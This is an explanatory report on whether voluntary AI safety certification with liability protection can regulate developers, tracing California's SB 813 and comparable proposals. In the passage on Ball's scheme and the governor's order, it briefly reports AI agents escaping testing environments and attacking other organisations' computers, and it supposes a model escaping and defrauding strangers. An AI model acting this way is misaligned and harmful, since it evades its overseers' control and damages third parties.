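# Can voluntary AI safety certification with liability protection regulate developers who face no penalty for staying out?

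## What certification, safe harbours and "no penalty" mean in law

In 2025, legislators and policy researchers in the United States took up voluntary safety certification with liability protection as a way of regulating artificial intelligence. A private body checks an AI developer, or one of its products, against a safety standard. Developers that pass gain some protection from lawsuits over harm their systems cause. Applying is optional, so developers can stay out without breaking a rule or paying a fine. Lawyers call the protection a safe harbour, meaning a legal rule that shields a party from some or all liability as long as the party meets stated conditions.

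California's Senate Bill 813 is the main example. When introduced in 2025, it offered near-complete liability protection for certified products, but it became law in September 2026 with no safe harbour. The policy researcher Dean Ball proposed a similar scheme in 2025 for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Both Ball's scheme and the early bill rely on fear of lawsuits where ordinary regulation relies on fines. How well this can work depends on some fairly technical law.

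### One certificate, from application to lawsuit

The parties that matter are a government, a certifier, a developer and a person who gets hurt. The certifier is the private body that does the checking. It was called a "multistakeholder regulatory organization" (MRO) in the 2025 versions of SB 813 and is called an "independent verification organization" (IVO) in the enacted law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee traced the path of a certificate under the March 2025 text in its analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

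An organisation that wanted to become a certifier would apply to the state's Attorney General with a plan. The plan would have to cover its auditing methods, its approach to particular dangers (cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that escape their developer's control), how long a certificate would last, and how large a model update would require a new one. The Attorney General would assess the plan, the staff and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, and could grant a three-year designation but could not change the plan. A developer could then choose to disclose the risks and incidents it knew of and submit to an audit. If the certifier found "heightened care" and good practice, it would issue the certificate.

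A developer sued over an injury would have been protected only if its certificate was in force when the injury happened. If the certificate lapsed in March, the developer would have had no protection for an accident in April. The certifier could withdraw a certificate, and the Attorney General could revoke the certifier's own designation, for instance after a certified model caused significant harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes revocation harsher. When the government revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

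Of the four parties, only the injured person has no role in the arrangement, yet she loses whatever compensation the developer is excused from paying. The Judiciary Committee made this point about immunity in general, saying that it forces injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible.

### Negligence, strict liability and a swindler

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money from the wrongdoer. The most general tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In California, section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law compensates.

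Most disputes are over breach. The court compares what the defendant did with the standard of care, the level of caution it expects of a reasonable person or firm in the defendant's position. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it, lists the usual considerations as how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome the precautions would have been. Following industry practice is some evidence of care, but not conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

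Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every sensible precaution. American courts apply versions of this rule to defective mass-produced goods, but whether an AI model counts as such a good is unsettled. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A certificate is evidence about care, so a legal rule that presumes a certified developer was careful would not protect it against a strict liability claim.

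Suppose a swindler pays for access to a developer's model and uses it to write messages that appear to come from a bank. Ana believes them and sends him her savings. The swindler vanishes, and Ana sues the developer, arguing that it could have detected and blocked this kind of use at little cost.

Under current law, Ana would probably lose even without a safe harbour. Negligence law broadly protects people against injury and property damage, but it covers *pure* economic loss, meaning lost money without either, only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York decision. Accountants prepared a careless audit report, and a lender relied on it and lost money. The lender recovered nothing because the accountants had no special relationship with it. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should expand the duty of care where a model itself behaves fraudulently,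 but he is wary of going as far as Ana needs. He argues that a general duty not to enable other people's frauds would expose a programming teacher to trial whenever a pupil turned to crime online.

A safe harbour is therefore worth little to a developer in this case, though one might expect it to be worth a lot. The 2025 versions of SB 813 did not clearly cover this case either, since they dealt with claims for personal injury or property damage. Ball, however, lists fraud among the harms his scheme is meant to prevent.

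We need to give Ana a better claim to compare the forms of protection. Suppose the swindler poses as a heating engineer and passes on instructions from the model that cause a fire, damaging her house. According to Lawfare, a developer owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even those with whom it has no contract. Ana can therefore get a court to consider whether the developer was careless, though the developer will answer that the crime was the swindler's.

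Ball thinks AI developers should not be liable when other people misuse their systems. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and he sees AI as a similar platform, with uses so varied that almost any misuse would count as foreseeable. Kierans and colleagues would instead treat AI companies like nuclear operators, which remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. Both analogies have some merit, but Ball himself notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Phone companies cannot opt out of their regulation, whereas in a voluntary scheme only the developers that join take on the regulation that is supposed to justify the protection.

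### Five forms of protection, from strongest to weakest

**Full immunity** bars the claim. In Ball's preferred version, certified developers are safe from all tort liability for misuse by others, so Ana's case would end without a court asking whether the developer took reasonable care. Ball makes an exception for a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, so Ana could still win if she proved something much worse than ordinary carelessness. The safe harbour also doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, or duties under statutes such as consumer protection law.

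An **affirmative defence** is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even if the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound. In the March 2025 text of SB 813, that fact was that the developer held a certificate. This differed formally from immunity because the developer would have had to raise the defence and prove it, but proving that it held a certificate would not have been hard. Even if Ana showed the court that the developer had skipped an obvious, cheap precaution, she would still lose. The Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity".

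The exceptions to a protection can matter as much as whether it is called a defence or an immunity. In some respects this defence was more generous than Ball's immunity. Its only exception was for intentional misconduct, so it would have covered gross negligence, and it was not limited to misuse by customers. The committee read it as also protecting businesses that deployed a certified product. It gave the hypothetical example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and owes nothing to the family of a pedestrian they kill.

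A **rebuttable presumption** is something a court takes as true until the other side brings enough evidence against it. The Judiciary Committee secured the change to a rebuttable presumption in April 2025. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill that reached it, describes a presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. Ana could overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, such as an internal warning about scams that nobody acted on.

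The presumption may not be worth much to the developer. The plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption that falls away when she produces good evidence adds only slightly to her formal burden. It may still have a practical effect. Ramakrishnan observes that evidentiary burdens in general raise the cost of suing, lower the settlements plaintiffs can expect and deter some from suing at all. Ball expects that some companies might decline to take part if they are offered only a presumption.

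A **cap on damages** limits how much a liable developer must pay but doesn't change the test for fault. The standard American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, as Kierans and colleagues describe it, caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Under a cap that high, the developer would still pay for Ana's house in full if she proved her case. But if the same model helped a criminal burn down a city, the damages would exceed the cap, and the victims as a group would not be fully compensated. In a catastrophe, therefore, a cap can protect a developer more than a presumption of care would, though it protects less in a case like Ana's. Ball floats the opposite arrangement, in which developers get full protection for incidents below a threshold, for example $500 million in property damage, and either only a presumption of care or no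 protection above it.

**Relevance as evidence** is the weakest form and the one California enacted. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit performed to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The developer could show Ana's jury its audit, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. This seems to add little to the law as it stood. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs' lawyers and opposed the 2025 bill, had told the Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a defendant complied with industry standards. Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law gives voluntary standards legal force even where no statute mentions them.

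### Three meanings of "no penalty"

The claim that a developer faces no penalty for staying out of such a scheme may mean any of three very different things.

"No penalty" may mean that there is *no fine for declining* certification. This is true of Ball's proposal and of every version of SB 813 since March 2025, and it is close to the definition of a voluntary scheme. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the enacted law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

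They may mean that there is *no new legal duty*, so that a developer outside the scheme need not meet the certifier's standards or let anyone audit it. The enacted SB 813 states explicitly that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California, and that failure to comply with a standard under the act does not by itself create liability. BSA, a trade association of software companies, noted in an August 2026 letter that the state has no other general requirement for private-sector AI audits.

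If "no penalty" means *no liability at all*, it is false, because a developer that stays out remains as open to lawsuits as before. Ramakrishnan lists about a dozen suits against Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI, many over suicides or other harm that families attribute to a chatbot. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother's negligence claim over her son's death to go forward, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. Statutes also bind developers that stay out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework whether or not they seek certification. Other California laws let people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots and bar defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

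A developer that stays out of a safe harbour gives up the liability protection it offers. That protection is worth no more than the liability it would have removed, so the developer gives up nothing where ordinary law already gives the victim nothing, as with Ana's stolen savings. Where a certificate is only one more piece of evidence, participants and non-participants are in nearly the same position before a jury.

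### Five tests of meaningful regulation

Whether such a scheme can regulate developers depends on what regulation is expected to do. According to the Judiciary Committee, ordinary liability compensates injured people and makes people careful before anyone is injured. A scheme that trades away some of that liability should produce at least as much care by other means. Five questions help determine whether it does.

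1. Whom does it cover? The number of members matters less than the share of the danger they account for. A scheme that enrols nine cautious companies and misses a reckless tenth may cover very little of it.
2. Does it change what they do? The right comparison is with what the same developers would have done without the scheme. A certificate for existing habits changes nothing, and one that replaces the fear of lawsuits with a checklist could make things worse.
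3. Does anyone check compliance? Ramakrishnan argues that liability by itself discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, because what they find may be used against them in court. He concludes that government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts have to do the checking in advance.
4. What follows a failure? A developer might flunk its audit, lose its certificate or simply leave. If it then carries on selling the same model on much the same legal terms, the standard has little behind it.
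5. Does it reach catastrophic harm? Lawsuits deter a company only up to what it can pay, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, and Kierans and colleagues draw a related lesson from nuclear power: a cap limits what the operator owes without limiting the damage an accident can do. A scheme could handle burnt houses perfectly well and still have no hold on the disasters that make people want to regulate frontier AI in the first place.

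## The proposals for AI and the laws that came of them

### A market that firms could not leave

Ball adapted his scheme from one that developers would have to join. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Regulatory Markets* in 2023. In their design, a government licenses several private regulators in the same field, which compete for business from the firms they regulate. Hadfield and Clark write, in a passage Ball quotes, that firms "must choose a regulator", though they may switch, and will choose by comparing cost and efficiency. The private regulators would write requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations, much as a public agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expected them to invent new methods, some of which would use AI.

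Ball kept the licences and the competition but made joining optional. In his proposal, certifiers compete with one another, and the certified market also competes with existing tort law, which some people think is more effective and less intrusive. Ball would put that belief to "a kind of market test" by letting each developer choose the system it prefers.

A developer's choice is a poor test of safety because it shows which system suits the developer, while the disagreement is about which system prevents more harm. The people at risk also have no say in that choice. Elsewhere in the paper, Ball suggests that lawmakers could judge certifiers by the number of injuries and property losses involving their clients' models, which is a better measure.

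The option to stay out also limits what a certifier can demand. In Hadfield and Clark's market, a firm that dislikes one regulator has to find another, but in Ball's it can go back to ordinary liability, so no certifier can impose requirements that cost developers more than the certificate is worth to them. Ball expects part of the certificate's value to come from reputation. Companies that want to automate office work for large customers, especially in regulated industries, need those customers' trust, and he thinks a government-backed certificate may matter more to them than an ordinary fine would.

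### Ball's seven steps

The scheme runs as follows.

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and can show that they are independent of the industry.
2. Developers may opt in. The certifier publishes its own technical standards for safety and security, and audits each developer once a year.
3. Certified developers receive a safe harbour from all tort liability for misuse of their models by other people.
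4. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licences.
5. The safe harbour does not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A certifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that fails to comply.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a certifier that was itself negligent, for instance because it ignored a developer's breaches.

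Ball would certify companies rather than models, because developers were already changing their models almost weekly when he wrote, and a certificate for one model would soon describe something that no longer existed. He wants the commission to have strong but narrow powers. It could license, investigate and revoke, but it would have no broad authority to make rules and would judge applicants mainly on their technical ability to do the certifying they proposed. Private certifiers would therefore decide what the standards contain. Ball welcomes this because he expects AI to change how regulation works. He imagines specialised certifiers for start-ups that build AI agents, or for developers that release their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download.

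Developers may flock to whichever certifier demands the least of them. Ball answers that if the commission revokes a certifier's authorization, all of its clients lose their liability protection, which gives each developer a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. He admits that this is a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by others. He wrote that few people would object to holding OpenAI liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, and his scheme leaves that liability in place. Something close to this happened in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and attacked other organisations' computers. A certificate under Ball's scheme would not have protected the developers from the victims' legal claims. Those incidents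 did more than any customer's misuse to push California towards stricter rules.

Ball wants the liability protection to cover the same harms as the standards. His certifiers would work on physical injury and property loss, because tort claims mostly concern those harms. If a legislature also wanted them to police algorithmic discrimination, he thinks it should add a safe harbour from liability under civil rights law.

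Ball offers two ways of weakening the reward. The first is to reduce or remove the protection for the largest incidents. He notes a practical difficulty with this, which is that courts normally work out the damages and the safe harbour exists to keep these cases out of court. The statute would therefore have to name a neutral party to value the damage beforehand. The second replaces full protection against misuse claims with a rebuttable presumption against every kind of tort claim. This protection is weaker but covers more claims, so it would give some help to a developer whose own agent had escaped, whereas the full safe harbour would give none.

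Ball defends the exchange partly because he thinks tort law compensates people badly. By his figures, victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort litigation, with the rest going to lawyers and administration, while the federal fund for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% to them. But the vaccine programme replaces lawsuits with payments from a fund, and Ball's scheme has no fund. Someone hurt by a customer's misuse would receive none of the money instead of half, unless she could prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

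### The sponsor

When Ball published the proposal, he was a fellow at Fathom and at two think tanks, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation. He thanked three Fathom staff members and said the views were his own. Fathom then sponsored SB 813, which in California means that it promoted the bill and worked with the senator who carried it. Fathom told the Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to have the expertise to become certifiers. The bill's March 2025 text required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier.

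Fathom, which supported the scheme's author, was also asking the state to adopt a version of the scheme and hoping for one of the few licences. Three groups that opposed the bill, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, doubted whether anyone in the United States except perhaps the sponsor could meet the qualifications. Fathom's support is therefore weak evidence that the design is good, though none of this shows that the design is bad.

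### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

The bill went through at least six forms in eighteen months.

| Version | Who checks | Whose standard | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MRO designated by the Attorney General | The MRO's own plan | Affirmative defence |
| Agreed in April 2025 | The same | The MRO's own plan, within minimum rules from the Attorney General | Rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only |
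| Between September 2025 and June 2026 | IVO designated by a state commission | The IVO's own plan | None |
| 16 June 2026 | Auditors and IVOs | Two tiers written by the commission | None |
| Agreed in July 2026 | The same | The same | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| 24 August 2026, signed 9 September | IVO designated by the Government Operations Agency | No state standard | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

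At the hearing on 29 April 2025, Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts answerable to the government could keep their standards up to date. An unusual mixture of business associations, consumer advocates and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no clear meaning, that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise, and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, wanted the state to build on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Judiciary Committee quoted no objection from either group to the liability protection.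 This suggests that even near-immunity did not make up for uncertainty about what a certifier might demand.

Consumer advocates objected to the liability protection itself. The three groups that had questioned Fathom's position imagined an armed AI drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane. In their example, the developer would owe the families nothing if a private body had certified the system and nobody had meant to hit the plane, even if the Attorney General had already begun to act against the certifier. They asked the senator to remove the protection and said it would be best to simply require regulation, as the state does for other dangerous products. The Consumer Attorneys argued that injured people would lose their rights if a certifier set poor standards.

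The committee largely agreed with these critics. It thought immunity would weaken developers' reasons to take care and that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. It also wrote that SB 1047, a stricter proposal that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, would have created a floor for AI governance, whereas SB 813 set a ceiling, because a developer would do just enough to keep its certificate.

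McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to the rebuttable presumption, and several less noticed changes came with it. Only developers would benefit, so the company in the committee's example, which puts dangerous self-driving cars on the road, would have faced ordinary liability again. Certifiers would certify particular models and applications, the opposite of Ball's approach. The Attorney General would also have to write minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and rules on conflicts of interest.

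An amendment then removed the presumption entirely, replaced the MROs with IVOs, and gave a new state commission the power to designate them. According to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, the amended text treats the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as existing law. Newsom signed that act in September 2025, so the amendment came after that and before the version of 16 June 2026, which builds on it. For some months, then, SB 813 offered developers no legal reward. They could have themselves checked, but any benefit would have depended on how customers and the public responded.

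### The commission and its two tiers

The June 2026 version was meant to make the check more meaningful. According to a July 2026 analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a seven-member commission would write two kinds of standard for each kind of AI system. Ordinary auditors could apply a "minimum compliance standard", which would test whether the system met the requirements of California law. IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors", would apply an "advanced safety standard", which would test whether the system went substantially beyond those requirements and produced demonstrable results in safety and security.

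Under this change, the state would write the standards and private bodies would apply them. In Ball's paper and the bill's earlier versions, private bodies wrote the standards themselves, and the state's role was to judge those bodies. The change also gave careful developers a goal beyond obeying the law.

Support grew. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that studies how California's government works, wanted one central institution for AI policy. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that a commission could revise its standards without a new statute, and thought the upper tier would give the better developers a credible way to show that they were better. Encode, another advocacy group, asked for the Legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed. The Consumer Attorneys and the three groups that had fought the shield in 2025 did not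 register as opponents.

The technology industry still objected. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge technical standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedures. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state definitions of best practice. Both points have some force, though the committee partly answered the first by suggesting specialised working groups.

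The July amendments brought back a legal reward in its weakest form. An audit performed "on the system or model in accordance with a standard published under this chapter" would be relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. The reference to a published standard was clear at that stage because the commission was going to publish standards online, each labeled with its tier and date.

On 24 August, amendments removed the commission and both tiers of standards. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed this in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. In its view, the state was creating an official class of auditor before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what an audit should examine. BSA also feared that customers and courts would trust the state's designation, even though the bill did not require an IVO to have a minimum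 level of experience, a record of successful audits or independent proof that its methods worked.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the senator's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the original timetable, the Government Operations Agency had until the start of 2028 to decide how organisations would apply to become IVOs and how it would suspend or remove them.

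### Reading section 8898.4

The act addresses lawsuits in only one short section. The first half of that section confirms that audits are optional and that the act does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard".

The word "solely" means that a plaintiff cannot win by proving only that the developer ignored a standard, but nothing in the section stops her from offering that fact alongside others. BSA had wanted the bill to prevent plaintiffs from using the absence of an audit, the decision not to hire an IVO or the failure to follow a standard as an independent ground for negligence. The enacted text, which the bill-tracking website GovBuddy reproduces, covers only the failure to follow a standard.

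The reward is in the second half of the section. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. A relevant fact helps to prove or disprove something in dispute, and a court normally lets the jury hear it. The developer therefore avoids one possible argument over whether its audit can be used as evidence.

The sentence refers only to whether an audit was performed, not to its result. Suppose that a year before the swindler posed as a heating engineer and gave the instructions that burned down part of Ana's house, an auditor had warned the developer that its model would readily impersonate tradesmen, and the developer had changed nothing. An audit would still have "been performed", so the developer could cite it as a sign of diligence. Ana could then show the jury the same audit as proof that the developer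 knew. Lawyers writing for Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, find the phrase unclear but think it suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit with bad results could just as well count against the developer.

The clause has other gaps. The 2025 versions protected a developer only if the certificate was in force when the injury happened. The enacted clause has no such condition, so on its face an audit from three model versions ago would qualify. It also omits the words "on the system or model", which were in the July text, so it does not require an audit of the product that caused the injury. A sensible judge or jury would give little weight to an audit of the wrong product, but the act does not require them to discount it.

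The clause also covers "an audit" by anyone, not only by an IVO. Although most of the act sets out how an organisation earns the state's designation, a developer gets the same advantage in court whether or not it hired a designated organisation. IVO status might still impress a jury or a customer, but the statute gives it no separate legal effect.

### Which standard?

The hardest question is what a "standard identified under this chapter" now means. The Legislature removed the commission, the only body with a duty to write standards for AI systems, and the clause's wording changed from "published" to "identified". Three parts of the remaining text could supply a meaning.

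The most likely candidate is the agency's duty to "identify and consider" existing standards, frameworks and best practices. This would bring in documents from ISO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks. But the agency has to consider them to decide who qualifies as an IVO, and a standard for judging auditors may not be suitable for judging a chatbot.

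The agency must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to give their views on the "identification of standards". This fits the wording of the clause better. But the agency's only stated duty regarding the groups' findings is to report them to the Legislature, and the act does not require anyone to adopt them.

The IVOs' own methods might also count as identified. An applicant has to tell the agency which benchmarks and methodologies it proposes to use, and a designated IVO has to summarise its "standards and methodologies" every year. On this reading, private bodies would again be writing the standards, as in Ball's design, but without his safe harbour. This is the least natural reading, because the agency would only have received a document describing the methods.

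BSA raised this problem in a letter two weeks before the act was signed. It asked who identifies a standard, by what procedure, and how a court should decide whether the standard fits the system and the harm in question. The act still does not specify any of this. The agency must publish the "requirements or criteria" it identifies, which may or may not include standards. A plain list would help a great deal. Without one, the first developer to rely on the clause will have to argue over what it means. The outcome may matter little, since courts could already consider compliance with industry standards.

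### The auditors' register

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It is compulsory for the auditors it regulates. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without first registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

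According to the summary on Mondaq, a registered auditor must describe its services and operating procedure, keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and meet independence rules. Each report must set out the audit's scope, results and limitations, the measures needed to fix any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety standards. The agency can investigate violations, strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

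The two acts make it illegal for an auditor to keep working without registering, but they don't require developers to hire one. California has set up the supply side of a market for audits, while demand depends on developers' own judgement or on a later statute that requires audits.

### The governor's order and the November recommendations

The later statute may be coming. On 18 September 2026, nine days after he signed SB 813, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the deadline for the IVO application rules and criteria forward to 1 May 2027. The order also directs the agency to complete key work on the auditors' register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

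The order also asked the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes in state law by 16 November. The agencies were to consider placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, verifying the safety documents those developers already have to produce, requiring an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the duty to report incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that outside audits and a kill switch were in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The attacks by escaped agents came between the veto and the order, which CalMatters describes as a response to public alarm.

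The governor's office released the recommendations on 18 November under the title *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would replace the voluntary approach for AI companies. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during the training, development and deployment of models. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

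IVOs would remain in this plan, but with a different role. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals to license them, to let the state revoke their licences, and to consider having officials assign them to developers. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report. Requiring developers to submit to a licensed private examiner is closer to the market she and Clark proposed in 2023 than anything in SB 813, though developers would lose the freedom to choose their examiner if officials assigned one.

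These are still only recommendations. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom's term is nearly over, so the decision on any bill may well fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Until the Legislature acts, developers have no duties under SB 813, just as in September.

### What other governments offer

Legislatures outside California are trying this too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws and bills on IVOs as they stood in October 2026. The voluntary ones differ mostly in what they reward.

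Connecticut has gone furthest. Its HB 5222, which became law in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems. (TechNet's letter on SB 813 places the pilot in a different bill, SB 5.) A company whose system passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This resembles California's reward but is more coherent in two ways. The state sets the standards for risk and harm, so it should be clear what an IVO is checking against. The benefit also goes to companies that an IVO has verified, whereas California's clause applies to any completed audit. The pilot is small, and it will take some lawsuits to find out how much the evidentiary support helps.

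Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, had not passed. The Attorney General would license IVOs that were independent of the industry and had rigorous methods for whichever risks they chose to assess, and could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues record the licence itself as the benefit, and it goes to the IVO rather than the developer. Letting each IVO choose its own risks keeps the scheme flexible, but a developer could then be verified for privacy and use the result to reassure people worried about biological weapons.

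Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only requires the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. It does not set up certification or offer any reward for it.

The Great American AI Act, which two members of the House released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would make twice-yearly audits mandatory for frontier developers. It would also give the IVOs, as private inspectors, immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so an IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model would be protected. The original version of SB 813 would instead have protected developers from lawsuits by people their products had injured.

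Two other measures reward developers without any certifier. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill would shield developers from civil liability for errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products with clients, provided the developers publish technical documentation about the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill relies on professionals to read this documentation and judge whether the tool is fit for the job. That may be reasonable for a surgeon choosing diagnostic software, but it does little for a stranger whom a criminal harms with the same model.

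The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits certain deliberate abuses, such as developing AI meant to encourage self-harm or crime, and lets the state's Attorney General seek financial penalties. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework or a comparable one. Adopting a framework is voluntary, but companies have some reason to do it because the same act creates the penalties that the defence removes. SB 813 has no such penalties. The Texas defence covers only the Attorney General's cases under the act, so it would not help a developer against a negligence claim like Ana's. The act's short list of deliberate abuses also leaves out most of the accidents that people fear from frontier models.

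## Which developers would join and which would stay out

Joining the schemes in California, Connecticut or Ohio is voluntary, so each will attract only the companies that find it worthwhile. A developer has to weigh the lawsuits it would avoid, and any other benefits of a certificate, against the cost of earning one. These benefits and costs vary widely between companies, and those that most need checking may have the least to gain.

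### A rule for joining

A developer that cares only about money will join if

E₀ − (1 − s)E₁ + B > K + F

E₀ is the developer's current expected liability per year, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by what the developer would have to pay. E₁ is the same figure once the developer has met the certifier's standard. The safe harbour removes a share s of E₁. B stands for other benefits, such as customers' trust. K is the yearly cost of the extra care, and F is the yearly cost of the audit.

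A developer that becomes more careful saves E₀ − E₁ even without a certificate, because it has fewer accidents to pay for. The safe harbour adds only sE₁, a share of the liability that remains. Only this extra saving can persuade a developer to do something it would not have done anyway.

Under the enacted SB 813, s is close to zero. In Ball's scheme, s is an average over all the claims a developer might face, but the scheme protects only against claims over misuse by customers. So s is high for a company that faces mostly such claims and low for one whose claims come from its own experiments.

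### Two invented developers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two developers could each cause a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. The safe harbour would block the resulting claims six times in ten, so s is 0.6. A certificate brings no other benefits. Neither company can pay out more than it owns, so each one counts a disaster as costing it all its assets.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
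|---|---|---|
| Assets | $10bn | $3bn |
| Yearly risk of disaster now | 0.2% | 1% |
| Yearly risk after meeting the standard | 0.18% | 0.4% |
| Expected liability now (E₀) | $20m | $30m |
| Expected liability after meeting the standard (E₁) | $18m | $12m |
| Liability left after the safe harbour | $7.2m | $4.8m |
| Saving from joining | $12.8m | $25.2m |
| Cost of care and audit (K + F) | $5m + $2m | $40m + $2m |
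| Net gain from joining | $5.8m | −$16.8m |
| Cut in expected harm if it joins | $10m | $300m |

Developer A joins and Developer B stays out. Half the industry has joined the scheme, but expected harm falls by only $10 million out of a possible $310 million.

Developer B's decision to stay out is bad for everyone else. Spending $40 million would prevent $300 million of expected damage, but most of that damage would fall on people it could never repay. Even full immunity would not persuade it to join, because it would save $30 million of expected liability but have to spend $42 million. The scheme has no penalty for staying out, though one of $17 million a year would be enough to make Developer B join.

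However, this result depends on the cost of the extra care. If it cost Developer B $20 million instead of $40 million, Developer B would gain $3.2 million by joining, and the scheme would secure the whole $310 million. Developer B would be equally dangerous at the outset in both cases.

The scheme also makes no difference if the extra care is cheap enough. If the care costs less than $18 million, Developer B would take it without a certificate, because the care alone reduces its liability by $18 million. If it costs more than $23.2 million, Developer B would stay out. The safe harbour changes what Developer B does only if the cost falls between those two figures, which is a fairly narrow range for a legislature to hit.

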